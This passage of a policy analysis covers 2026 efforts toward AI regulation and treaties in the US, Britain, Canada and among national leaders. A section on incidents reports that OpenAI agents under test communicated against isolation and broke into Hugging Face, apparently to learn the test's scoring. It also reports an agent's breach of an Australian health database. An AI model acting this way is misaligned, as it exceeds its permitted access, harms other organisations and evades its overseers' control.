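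The Senate talks already faced a dispute over how far the law should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. The alliance that defeated the moratorium has so far protected state laws but has not produced a federal one.

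### Who has asked for an international agreement

In 2025, members of Congress from both parties agreed more easily on competing with China than on negotiating with it. That November, Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced a resolution on American "dominance" in AI. "We cannot allow China to leap ahead of us", Coons said in a statement from his office, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance* (2025). They wanted to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican, joined them, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

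The only international proposal from that autumn was much smaller, a House resolution on a regional AI strategy for the Americas that Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat, introduced in October. LegiScan's *US HR836* (2025) lists no other sponsor and no action after the House referred the resolution to two committees.

Democrats were still mostly thinking about competition in May 2026, when Trump went to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. Seven Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party set out what they wanted from the meeting in *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026). They covered soybeans, steel, Taiwan and human rights, and two warned Trump not to bargain away controls on chips, but none asked for an AI agreement. Bernie Sanders did ask for one in a statement reported by MeriTalk. He wanted the two countries to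 share technical information, agree on safety standards and perhaps set "AI redlines".

When Xi came to Washington in September, many more Democrats took up the idea. On 18 September, 29 House Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and the treasury. They wanted a continuing dialogue with China, shared red lines, a permanent channel for AI emergencies, and talks between the two governments on the spread of advanced AI to others (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). The summer's incidents had probably changed minds. The letter also cited a warning that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had issued the week before.

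Five days later, 17 senators went further and asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier models. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they wrote that the agreement should include "technological verification" that both sides were keeping their promises. All 17 were Democrats, and they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

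The only bipartisan request came on 24 September from the Problem Solvers Caucus, a House group of moderate Democrats and Republicans. Its two leaders and its AI working group wrote to Trump, asking him to lead international efforts on safety standards. They wanted the United States and China to coordinate on testing models and reporting incidents (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026), and they wanted "clear consequences" for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure. The caucus's summary of the letter mentions neither a pause nor a treaty.

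By party, the requests for international AI cooperation look like this:

| Request | Democrats and independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Regional strategy for the Americas, October 2025 | Espaillat | None |
| Bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Sanders, Greg Casar | None |
| House letter, 18 September 2026 | 29 representatives | None |
| Senate letter, 23 September 2026 | 17 senators | None |
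| Problem Solvers Caucus letter, 24 September 2026 | Tom Suozzi, with the working group | Brian Fitzpatrick, with the working group |

Democrats still supported export controls when they began asking for talks. On the day of the Senate letter, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference on the summit while Senate Democrats pressed Trump over the controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The two demands are compatible if the United States uses chips as leverage in negotiations, but China may see the controls as proof that the United States mainly wants to hold it back.

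CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed at the summit to set up a channel for AI safety. It resembles the emergency channel the House Democrats had requested, but they can claim little credit for it because the administration had planned to discuss AI before they wrote. A channel lets governments warn each other of danger but does not limit what anyone may build.

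### What the bills would do about other countries

Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the full plan for their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to pause the development of advanced AI until the department had rules in place, and would then need federal approval to deploy the most advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means losing the right to exist.

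*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires AI to outperform all humans. Under the bill, a system only has to "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or be easy to modify so that it does. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet that test. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition would make the bill harder to pass, and a treaty that copied it would require China to give up products that its companies already sell.

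One clause of the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence covers international policy. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the clause would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Congress can state such a policy, but it cannot make a president negotiate. The sponsors' summary does not describe inspections or set a deadline, and the American ban would not depend on China accepting one too.

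Casar compared the plan to nuclear non-proliferation in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. The comparison is only partly right. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons for the time being, which made it much easier for them to accept. The bill's approach would not let anyone have a superintelligence, including the United States.

Sanders had tried a more forceful way of spreading American rules six months earlier. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, workers and the environment. One section would prohibit exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to require government review of AI products before release, a share of the gains for workers, and union jobs at new data centres. Hardly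 any country would qualify, and the United States has no such laws. The ban would therefore block exports to Britain and Japan as well as China, and might turn potential treaty partners into opponents.

Other bills on advanced AI are mainly domestic. One is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 in the House (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) compares it with two other major proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

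In June 2026 Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposed a defence bill amendment on AI systems that might develop ambition or self-preservation. He asked only that the government work with American companies on research to control such systems (Sherman, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

These domestic bills could still help the United States enforce a treaty. If it promised China that no company would train a model above a certain size, a federal agency would need the legal power to inspect American companies and stop violations. A regulator created for domestic reasons could later take on that role. The SAFE AI Act draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what supporters of an international slowdown want.

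### The case against a deal with China

In a letter to the administration before the May summit, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made the most careful argument against an ambitious agreement. He thinks AI could change world politics as much as atomic weapons did. He also thinks the most important threshold may be AI that is better than humans at making breakthroughs in AI research, because such systems could rapidly improve their successors. *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), published by his office, quotes him as saying that "America must reach this threshold before the PRC" (China).

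Some Democrats have reasoned the same way. Ritchie Torres of New York told a House hearing in June 2025 that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and "set the rules for the rest of the world", according to MeriTalk.

Banks also doubts that anyone could enforce a treaty. He says that China has a long history of breaking its commitments and that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, goes further and argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat (NIPP, 2026). It reasons that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

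The history of Soviet cheating gives this argument some support, but it also shows the value of inspections and satellites. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for no inspections. When it built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of its missile-defence treaty, American satellites found the site, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. Either outcome is possible with an AI treaty, depending on how well each country could detect large training runs in the other. The 17 senators therefore asked for verification, as Mark Beall had in his testimony to Congress.

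Supporters also answer that a deal does not need much trust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote before the May summit that the two countries could take practical steps against shared risks while competing vigorously, MeriTalk reported. According to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), Beall and two other American researchers had just been to China to discuss the loss of control over AI with Chinese counterparts. They argued for working together on that danger.

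Banks himself left room for a limited agreement. He suggested that the United States first ask whether it would want a policy for its own security "even if we knew the PRC may cheat". If so, it was worth asking China to adopt it too. Incident reporting would probably pass this test, because the United States would want to know about escaped models whatever China did. Banks asked the administration which incidents companies should have to report, and the House Democrats and the Problem Solvers Caucus wanted the two countries to exchange such reports.

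A ban on superintelligence is a harder case because Sanders and Banks would disagree about whether it passes Banks's test. Sanders would impose a ban on American companies whether or not China agreed, while Banks wants America to be first to automate AI research. They disagree partly about China's honesty and partly about whether being first would make Americans safer if nobody knew how to control the result. Banks concedes that the question of control is unresolved, which weakens his case for getting there first.

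The third objection is that limits would harm innovation. According to Gage, investors who oppose strict rules say that regulation protects established companies and helps China. Even a treaty that also bound China would delay whatever medicines or economic growth faster AI development would have produced, and supporters have to argue that safety justifies the delay. Cantwell and her colleagues hardly discussed this tradeoff. They wrote that cooperation would protect both American safety and leadership, which may be true of common testing rules but is much less obvious for a pause.

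Some critics of China have unintentionally given supporters of a pause an argument. Tillis complained in May that Chinese companies had been "caught red handed" training their models on the answers of American ones. If that copying explains much of China's progress, slowing American models would slow Chinese ones too, and America might lose less of its lead than opponents of a pause fear. But Chinese companies also do their own research, so a pause would only partly slow them.

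### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI was a large source of campaign money for the first time in the November 2026 elections. Political groups focused on AI reported spending $72.3 million on races, independently of the candidates, by 6 November, according to Gage. This total does not include everything their donors gave. Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed the AI industry's influence spent $44.4 million.

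Leading the Future, the main network against strict regulation, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman. It wanted one federal law to replace the states' rules. Its candidates lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, though others it backed won in safe seats. In South Carolina, it spent at least $3.2 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

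Much of the money on the other side also came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the Public First network. The network supported candidates of both parties who favoured binding rules for frontier models. Anthropic may have had the moral motives of Yandle's Baptists, the commercial motives of his bootleggers, or both. Public First's Democrats won, but of the five Republicans named in Gage's account, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska did.

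Two further groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against politicians they associated with the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance received money from AI workers and from the American Federation of Teachers, which had helped draft the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The two groups advertised that all eleven of their targets had lost, but this counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups had opposed him. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

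The Future of Life Institute's head of US policy said in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman 2026) that Americans in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI. The defeats of Republicans backed by Public First count against this, because they should have done better if voters had mainly been choosing candidates for their views on AI. Transformer's post-election analysis, "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

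The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted, because no candidate's party was on the ballot. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures in ten states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. But like the exit polls on data centres, these votes do not show support for a treaty, and Gage's account of what the spending groups believed does not mention one. The groups were fighting over federal and state rules and over who controls AI, so voters gave the new members of Congress no clear instruction about international agreements.

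### How many Republicans a treaty would need

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Democrats and their two independent allies held 47 seats before the election. The results Gage reports include the loss of five Republican seats, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio and South Carolina. If Democrats won those five and kept all their own, they have at least 52 seats, and a treaty would need at most 15 Republican votes.

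Fifteen Republicans would be almost twice as many as the eight who voted for the UN disability convention in 2012. The calculation also assumes that every Democrat would vote yes. Only 17 of the 47 senators on the Democratic side signed the September letter, and some of the others may think more like Coons. A congressional-executive agreement would be easier because it would normally need 60 votes to end debate, so 52 Democrats would need only eight Republicans.

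The election may also have removed some of the Republicans most open to persuasion. Collins, who helped to defeat the moratorium, lost in Maine. Many of the remaining Republicans represent safe states and have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat. Hawley and Paul also represent safe states, yet they opposed the White House over the moratorium. But they were defending their states' powers against Washington, and a treaty would give Washington new duties and could restrict those powers.

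Trump's position will therefore probably matter more than the number of Democrats. Until his term ends in January 2029, he would have to negotiate any treaty and submit it to the Senate, and he could veto an ordinary law. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", made a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Trump too might win over Republicans whom a Democratic president could not. An exchange of incident reports that passed Banks's test would be the easiest agreement for Republicans to support, but Trump could probably conclude it alone, without a Senate vote.

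## The campaign for a treaty among British and Canadian legislators

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, recruits legislators one at a time. Between December 2024 and May 2026 it persuaded 125 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies to sign a statement that asked only for domestic regulation. In June 2026 it launched a Canadian statement, backed by more than 30 lawmakers, that called for an international ban on superintelligence. More than 70 British MPs and peers requested a treaty that September.

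### How ControlAI recruits a legislator

ControlAI has joined the American coalition around the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but its own method is to write to legislators its staff have never met and ask for a meeting, rather than to hold conferences. At the meeting, staff explain "without mincing words" the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction (ControlAI, 2026). They then ask the legislator to sign a short statement and be named on the group's website. Later they ask supporters for more, such as a speech, an amendment or a bill. Because everyone signs separately, a Conservative and a socialist can both support the campaign without meeting.

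In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, a policy adviser at the group, describes briefing more than 70 British politicians by mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs and about as many were peers. The others sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The figures for the campaign's success come from ControlAI or people close to it. ControlAI says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, and that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, gives a British rate of 48.5%. It is an assessment by members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI commented on the draft, and the assessment discloses this conflict of interest.

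The 48.5% rate covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. ControlAI had briefed over 150 British parliamentarians, and half of 150 is 75, so about 50 of the 125 signatories probably signed without a meeting or already supported the campaign. The rate is also weak evidence about legislators in general, because those who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

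ControlAI's campaign grew quickly for its size. About three people worked on it full-time in Britain, and they had no contacts in Parliament at the start. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign began. By comparison, the climate campaign Zero Hour took five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. Public pressure contributed little to ControlAI's total. Its British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

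### What the British legislators signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It calls on the United Kingdom to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not mention a ban or a treaty.

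Labour had made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so its MPs could sign without contradicting party policy. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour supporter argued that a law limited to the most powerful systems would let more specialised AI thrive. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, could become the regulator. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, favours a much stricter approach. He said in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that countries should prohibit superintelligence.

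More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025. Of the 125 signatories in May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, 44 in the Commons and 49 in the Lords. ControlAI lists their names without their parties, but most of their parties are easy to identify. Of the 44 MPs, 25 won their seats for Labour, five for the Scottish National Party, four each for the Greens and the Welsh nationalists of Plaid Cymru, and two for parties in Northern Ireland. Only three are Conservatives and one is a Liberal Democrat. Nobody from Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, appears on the list.

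The campaign has cross-party support, but its signatories in the Commons lean clearly to the left. Those in the Lords are more balanced and include the bishops of Oxford and Hereford and many Conservatives, among them Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

### Debates, an amendment and a bill

Lord Fairfax, who had signed the statement, secured a debate on superintelligence in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. He feared that the government might have only about five years to protect humanity from it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. When peers asked about it again on 26 January, the government answered that people still debated how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

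In a second debate three days later, one speaker compared superintelligence to research on human embryos. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not keep embryos alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, before anyone could keep them alive that long. The rule became a model for other countries (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is a good precedent for setting a limit before a technology exists, but a weaker one for a treaty, because the 14-day rule spread through national laws and guidelines, and no government expected to gain military power by breaking it.

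Some peers also pressed the government about the Council of Europe's convention, which Britain has signed but not ratified. On 3 February the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter of ControlAI's campaign, dismissed a minister's praise for the convention as "fine words", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The government said more generally that day that it would legislate "where necessary" and carefully, without stifling innovation.

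Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has done the most to turn the campaign into legislation. On 18 March he tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. In July Sobel was urging the House of Lords to take up the idea, so the Commons had apparently not adopted it.

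On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security through its ability to neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids arguments about how to compare machines with human minds, but it is hard to test whether a model could defeat an army.

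The drafters therefore also restrict what they call precursors. Ministers would have to monitor large amounts of computing power and prescribe precautions against AI systems becoming better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons. Letting AI systems do AI research largely on their own would be a crime. Individuals could be imprisoned for life, and companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Leading AI companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, so the law could quickly affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

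The bill would not apply to work done wholly abroad. If Google moved that work to California, Britain would lose the jobs and still face the danger, so the international part of the bill is essential. The home secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting every six months, and report to Parliament each year on progress. This is more demanding than the Sanders-Casar bill, which would only make such an agreement an aim of American policy. But the home secretary would still only have to try, and Sobel admitted in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill might not deliver an agreement on its own.

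When he introduced it, Sobel told MPs that "we need to take back control" (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), repeating the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. In Washington, opponents of international AI rules usually appeal to sovereignty, but Sobel argued for a treaty on the same grounds, saying that a country with an uncontrollable machine in its data centres would not be sovereign.

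### The letter to the prime minister

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They wanted Britain to build "a coalition of the willing", which suggests they did not expect every major power to join at the start.

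The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but said it was exploring future interventions (BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*). In July it had told the Lords that it was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Sobel's bill had little chance of passing without government support. The Commons scheduled its second reading for Friday 13 November. On the Fridays set aside for backbenchers' bills, bills introduced the way Sobel's was normally come after others, and a single MP can block a bill that the House has had no time to debate. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills just to raise awareness.

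### Canada's call for an international ban

ControlAI's work in Canada depends largely on one person, Samuel Buteau, who used to research AI safety with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The group says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Its representatives also testified to committees of both houses. Connor Leahy, its US director, spoke to senators who were studying AI in the communications industry, according to a transcript from the Senate of Canada. In April 2026, a witness told another Senate hearing that the government should ban superintelligence to protect democracy and prevent human extinction (The Wire Report, *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion*, 2026). A witness before a House of Commons committee asked Canada to begin negotiating an international ban, according to a transcript from the Government of Canada.

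ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada, launched that June, makes much the same demand. It says superintelligent systems could "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and urges Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit their development. That phrase, which Ronald Reagan used about his nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, addresses the objection that rivals would cheat. The signatories did not say who would verify compliance or how.

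Three Liberal MPs signed, including the former cabinet ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, as did four Conservative MPs, an independent MP and seven senators. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists several of them who are not on ControlAI's page. Martin Champoux signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that wants Quebec to become independent. The total passes 30 only if it includes the whole Bloc, which won 22 seats in 2025. A party's collective support may carry more weight in Parliament than individual signatures, but it does not show that ControlAI persuaded each of those MPs.

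Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney was among the national leaders who signed a call for control of frontier AI in 2026, but signing it did not commit him to negotiating a ban.

### A stronger demand and fewer signatures

| Text | Signatories | Demand at home | Demand abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| British statement | 125 by May 2026, including 32 outside Westminster | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | None |
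| Letter to Burnham, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | A ban on superintelligence | An international agreement, pursued through the G20 |
| Canadian statement, June 2026 | More than 30, including the whole Bloc | Protection from superintelligence as a security priority | A ban with verification |

Citing the 125 British signatories as supporters of a treaty overstates what they signed. The letter to Burnham is better evidence of support for one. John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, signed both texts, so at least some supporters of regulation were also willing to support a ban.

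In Canada, sixteen people have signed by name, out of more than 120 whom ControlAI briefed. Even if all the Bloc's MPs are counted as signatories, the share who signed is below a third, compared with about half in Britain. The stronger demand may have discouraged some Canadians from signing, but the Canadian campaign is also newer, so ControlAI had less time to ask for signatures.

The group has begun similar work in Germany and the United States. Its German page names one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and followed the original text so closely that it still urged Canada to negotiate (ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*). Its staff briefed 18 members of the US Congress in about nine months, according to lgonza. The group plans to work in every G7 country because it thinks a critical mass of states must take superintelligence as seriously as nuclear war before they will pay for inspections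 or impose sanctions. The plan does not yet include China or any other country outside the G7.

### Have the signatures moved a government?

Signing is arguably a very small commitment for a legislator. The British statement does not bind anyone to vote for a bill, and it repeats a promise that the governing party had already made. lgonza rates signing it as a high commitment, but gives public support for specific legislation as the example of one, and the statement names no bill. Sponsoring the shutdown amendment or asking the prime minister for a ban was a greater commitment, and fewer people did either.

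Legislators in Britain and Canada have less formal power over treaties than American senators. Ministers decide whether to negotiate, and Parliament normally becomes involved only once there is a text. ControlAI therefore has to influence ministers through backbenchers, while AI companies can often speak to ministers directly. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. Such meetings are normal in government and do not prove that companies got what they wanted.

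Legislators' signatures have sometimes preceded a major law. Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 MPs, nearly two thirds of the Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began. By comparison, ControlAI has signatures from about 7% of MPs.

The British government's tone changed during 2026. In January it questioned whether superintelligence was achievable. On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). ControlAI's supporters had spent the year making a similar argument, and they probably made it easier for him to raise the subject.

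But Burnham had more immediate reasons. He read to the committee from a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, adds that a parliamentary report published two weeks earlier had set out many of the same principles. The summer's incidents had also made the danger easier to believe, and Sobel used the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face to argue for his bill.

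Burnham has said he will put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, as Sobel and the letter's signatories had asked. The United States and China are both members, which makes the G20 a more useful place to discuss a treaty than the G7. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could keep a ban out of the group's conclusions.

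## The 2026 call by national leaders for control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for international control of the most advanced AI models. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. It is not a treaty, but the signatories' governments can vote at the United Nations to start negotiations, which pastors, broadcasters and backbench MPs cannot do.

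### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) could hack. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated, and its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers.

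Until then, people who warned about losing control of AI had relied mostly on laboratory experiments and predictions, but now they could point to a safety test that had harmed another company.

In another incident, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database of health statistics in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September, two days after he signed the leaders' call. Australia can punish a company after such a breach, but it has no authority over how an American company tests its models in the United States, which is an argument for rules that several countries share.

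### A stricter demand from 2025

A year before the leaders' call, former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI researchers had asked governments for more than the leaders did. On 22 September 2025, they launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines and urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". In their launch announcement, they warned of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, human rights abuses and the loss of human control (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). They left governments to choose the exact limits.

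The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Mary Robinson and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, the kind of inspectorate that an AI agreement would need, also supported the call. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* expressed doubt at the time that the United States or China would slow down to adopt red lines.

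That doubt was justified, because by 5 December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had not concluded a general agreement on red lines. They will almost certainly miss the deadline. The leaders' call nevertheless includes a weaker version of red lines. The leaders wanted states to meet when an AI system crosses a certain threshold, whereas a red line is a prohibition.

### Three requests

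Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb led the initiative. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that have recently evaded safeguards during testing and gained access to real-world systems, but does not name OpenAI. It says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and makes three requests.

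The first request is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. It is odd to ask companies for mandatory tests, because only a government can mandate them. The request also doesn't quite fit the incident that prompted it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so requiring tests before release would not by itself have prevented the attack, though rules on how to run dangerous tests safely might have.

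The second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. With shared reporting, Australia could have heard about the June breach months earlier. Shared reporting would also be fairly easy to agree on, since it does not require anyone to stop developing AI.

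The third is the most ambitious. The leaders want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" with three abilities:

- Setting standards. AI companies now choose many of their own safety tests, which makes it hard to compare the results. An international body could define common ones.
- Enabling verification. This could mean sending inspectors into laboratories. It could also mean only giving national authorities the tools to do their own checks, since the text says "enable" and not "carry out".
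- Convening states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The text does not say what the thresholds are. One could be an AI system that can do most AI research without human help. Someone would have to test for that ability and report it, and the institution would then call governments together.

The institution could call such a meeting, but the text does not give it the power to order a company to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency has its own inspectors, and its board can report a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The leaders did not ask for an AI institution with enforcement powers, although the Vatican appeal of September 2025 had included that request. They also did not mention a treaty or superintelligence.

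A treaty might still be necessary. The UN General Assembly can create a body by resolution, as it did with its scientific panel on AI, but a resolution cannot give inspectors a right to enter a laboratory against the host government's wishes. States would have to grant that right, normally in a treaty. If they only want a place to meet and compare tests, a resolution would be enough.

Stubb and Støre explained their reasons in a Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stubb said that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Støre emphasised AI's benefits for companies and public services, but said that the most advanced models must be developed at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

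### Socialists, conservatives and monarchies

The text has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Future of Life Institute counted 22, but the names in the Finnish version come from 20 countries. The table groups the signatories by political family and lists presidents who stand above party politics under their former party.

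| Political family | Signatories at launch |
|---|---|
| Social democrats and socialists (6) | Støre (Norway), Albanese (Australia), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Pedro Sánchez (Spain), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Liberals (4) | Mark Carney (Canada), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Micheál Martin (Ireland) |
| Centre-right and conservatives (7) | Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye) |
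| Other parties, or none (5) | William Ruto (Kenya), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Abdullatif Al Zayani (Bahrain), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Martin's party sits with the liberals in the European Parliament, for example, but many people in Ireland would call it centre-right.

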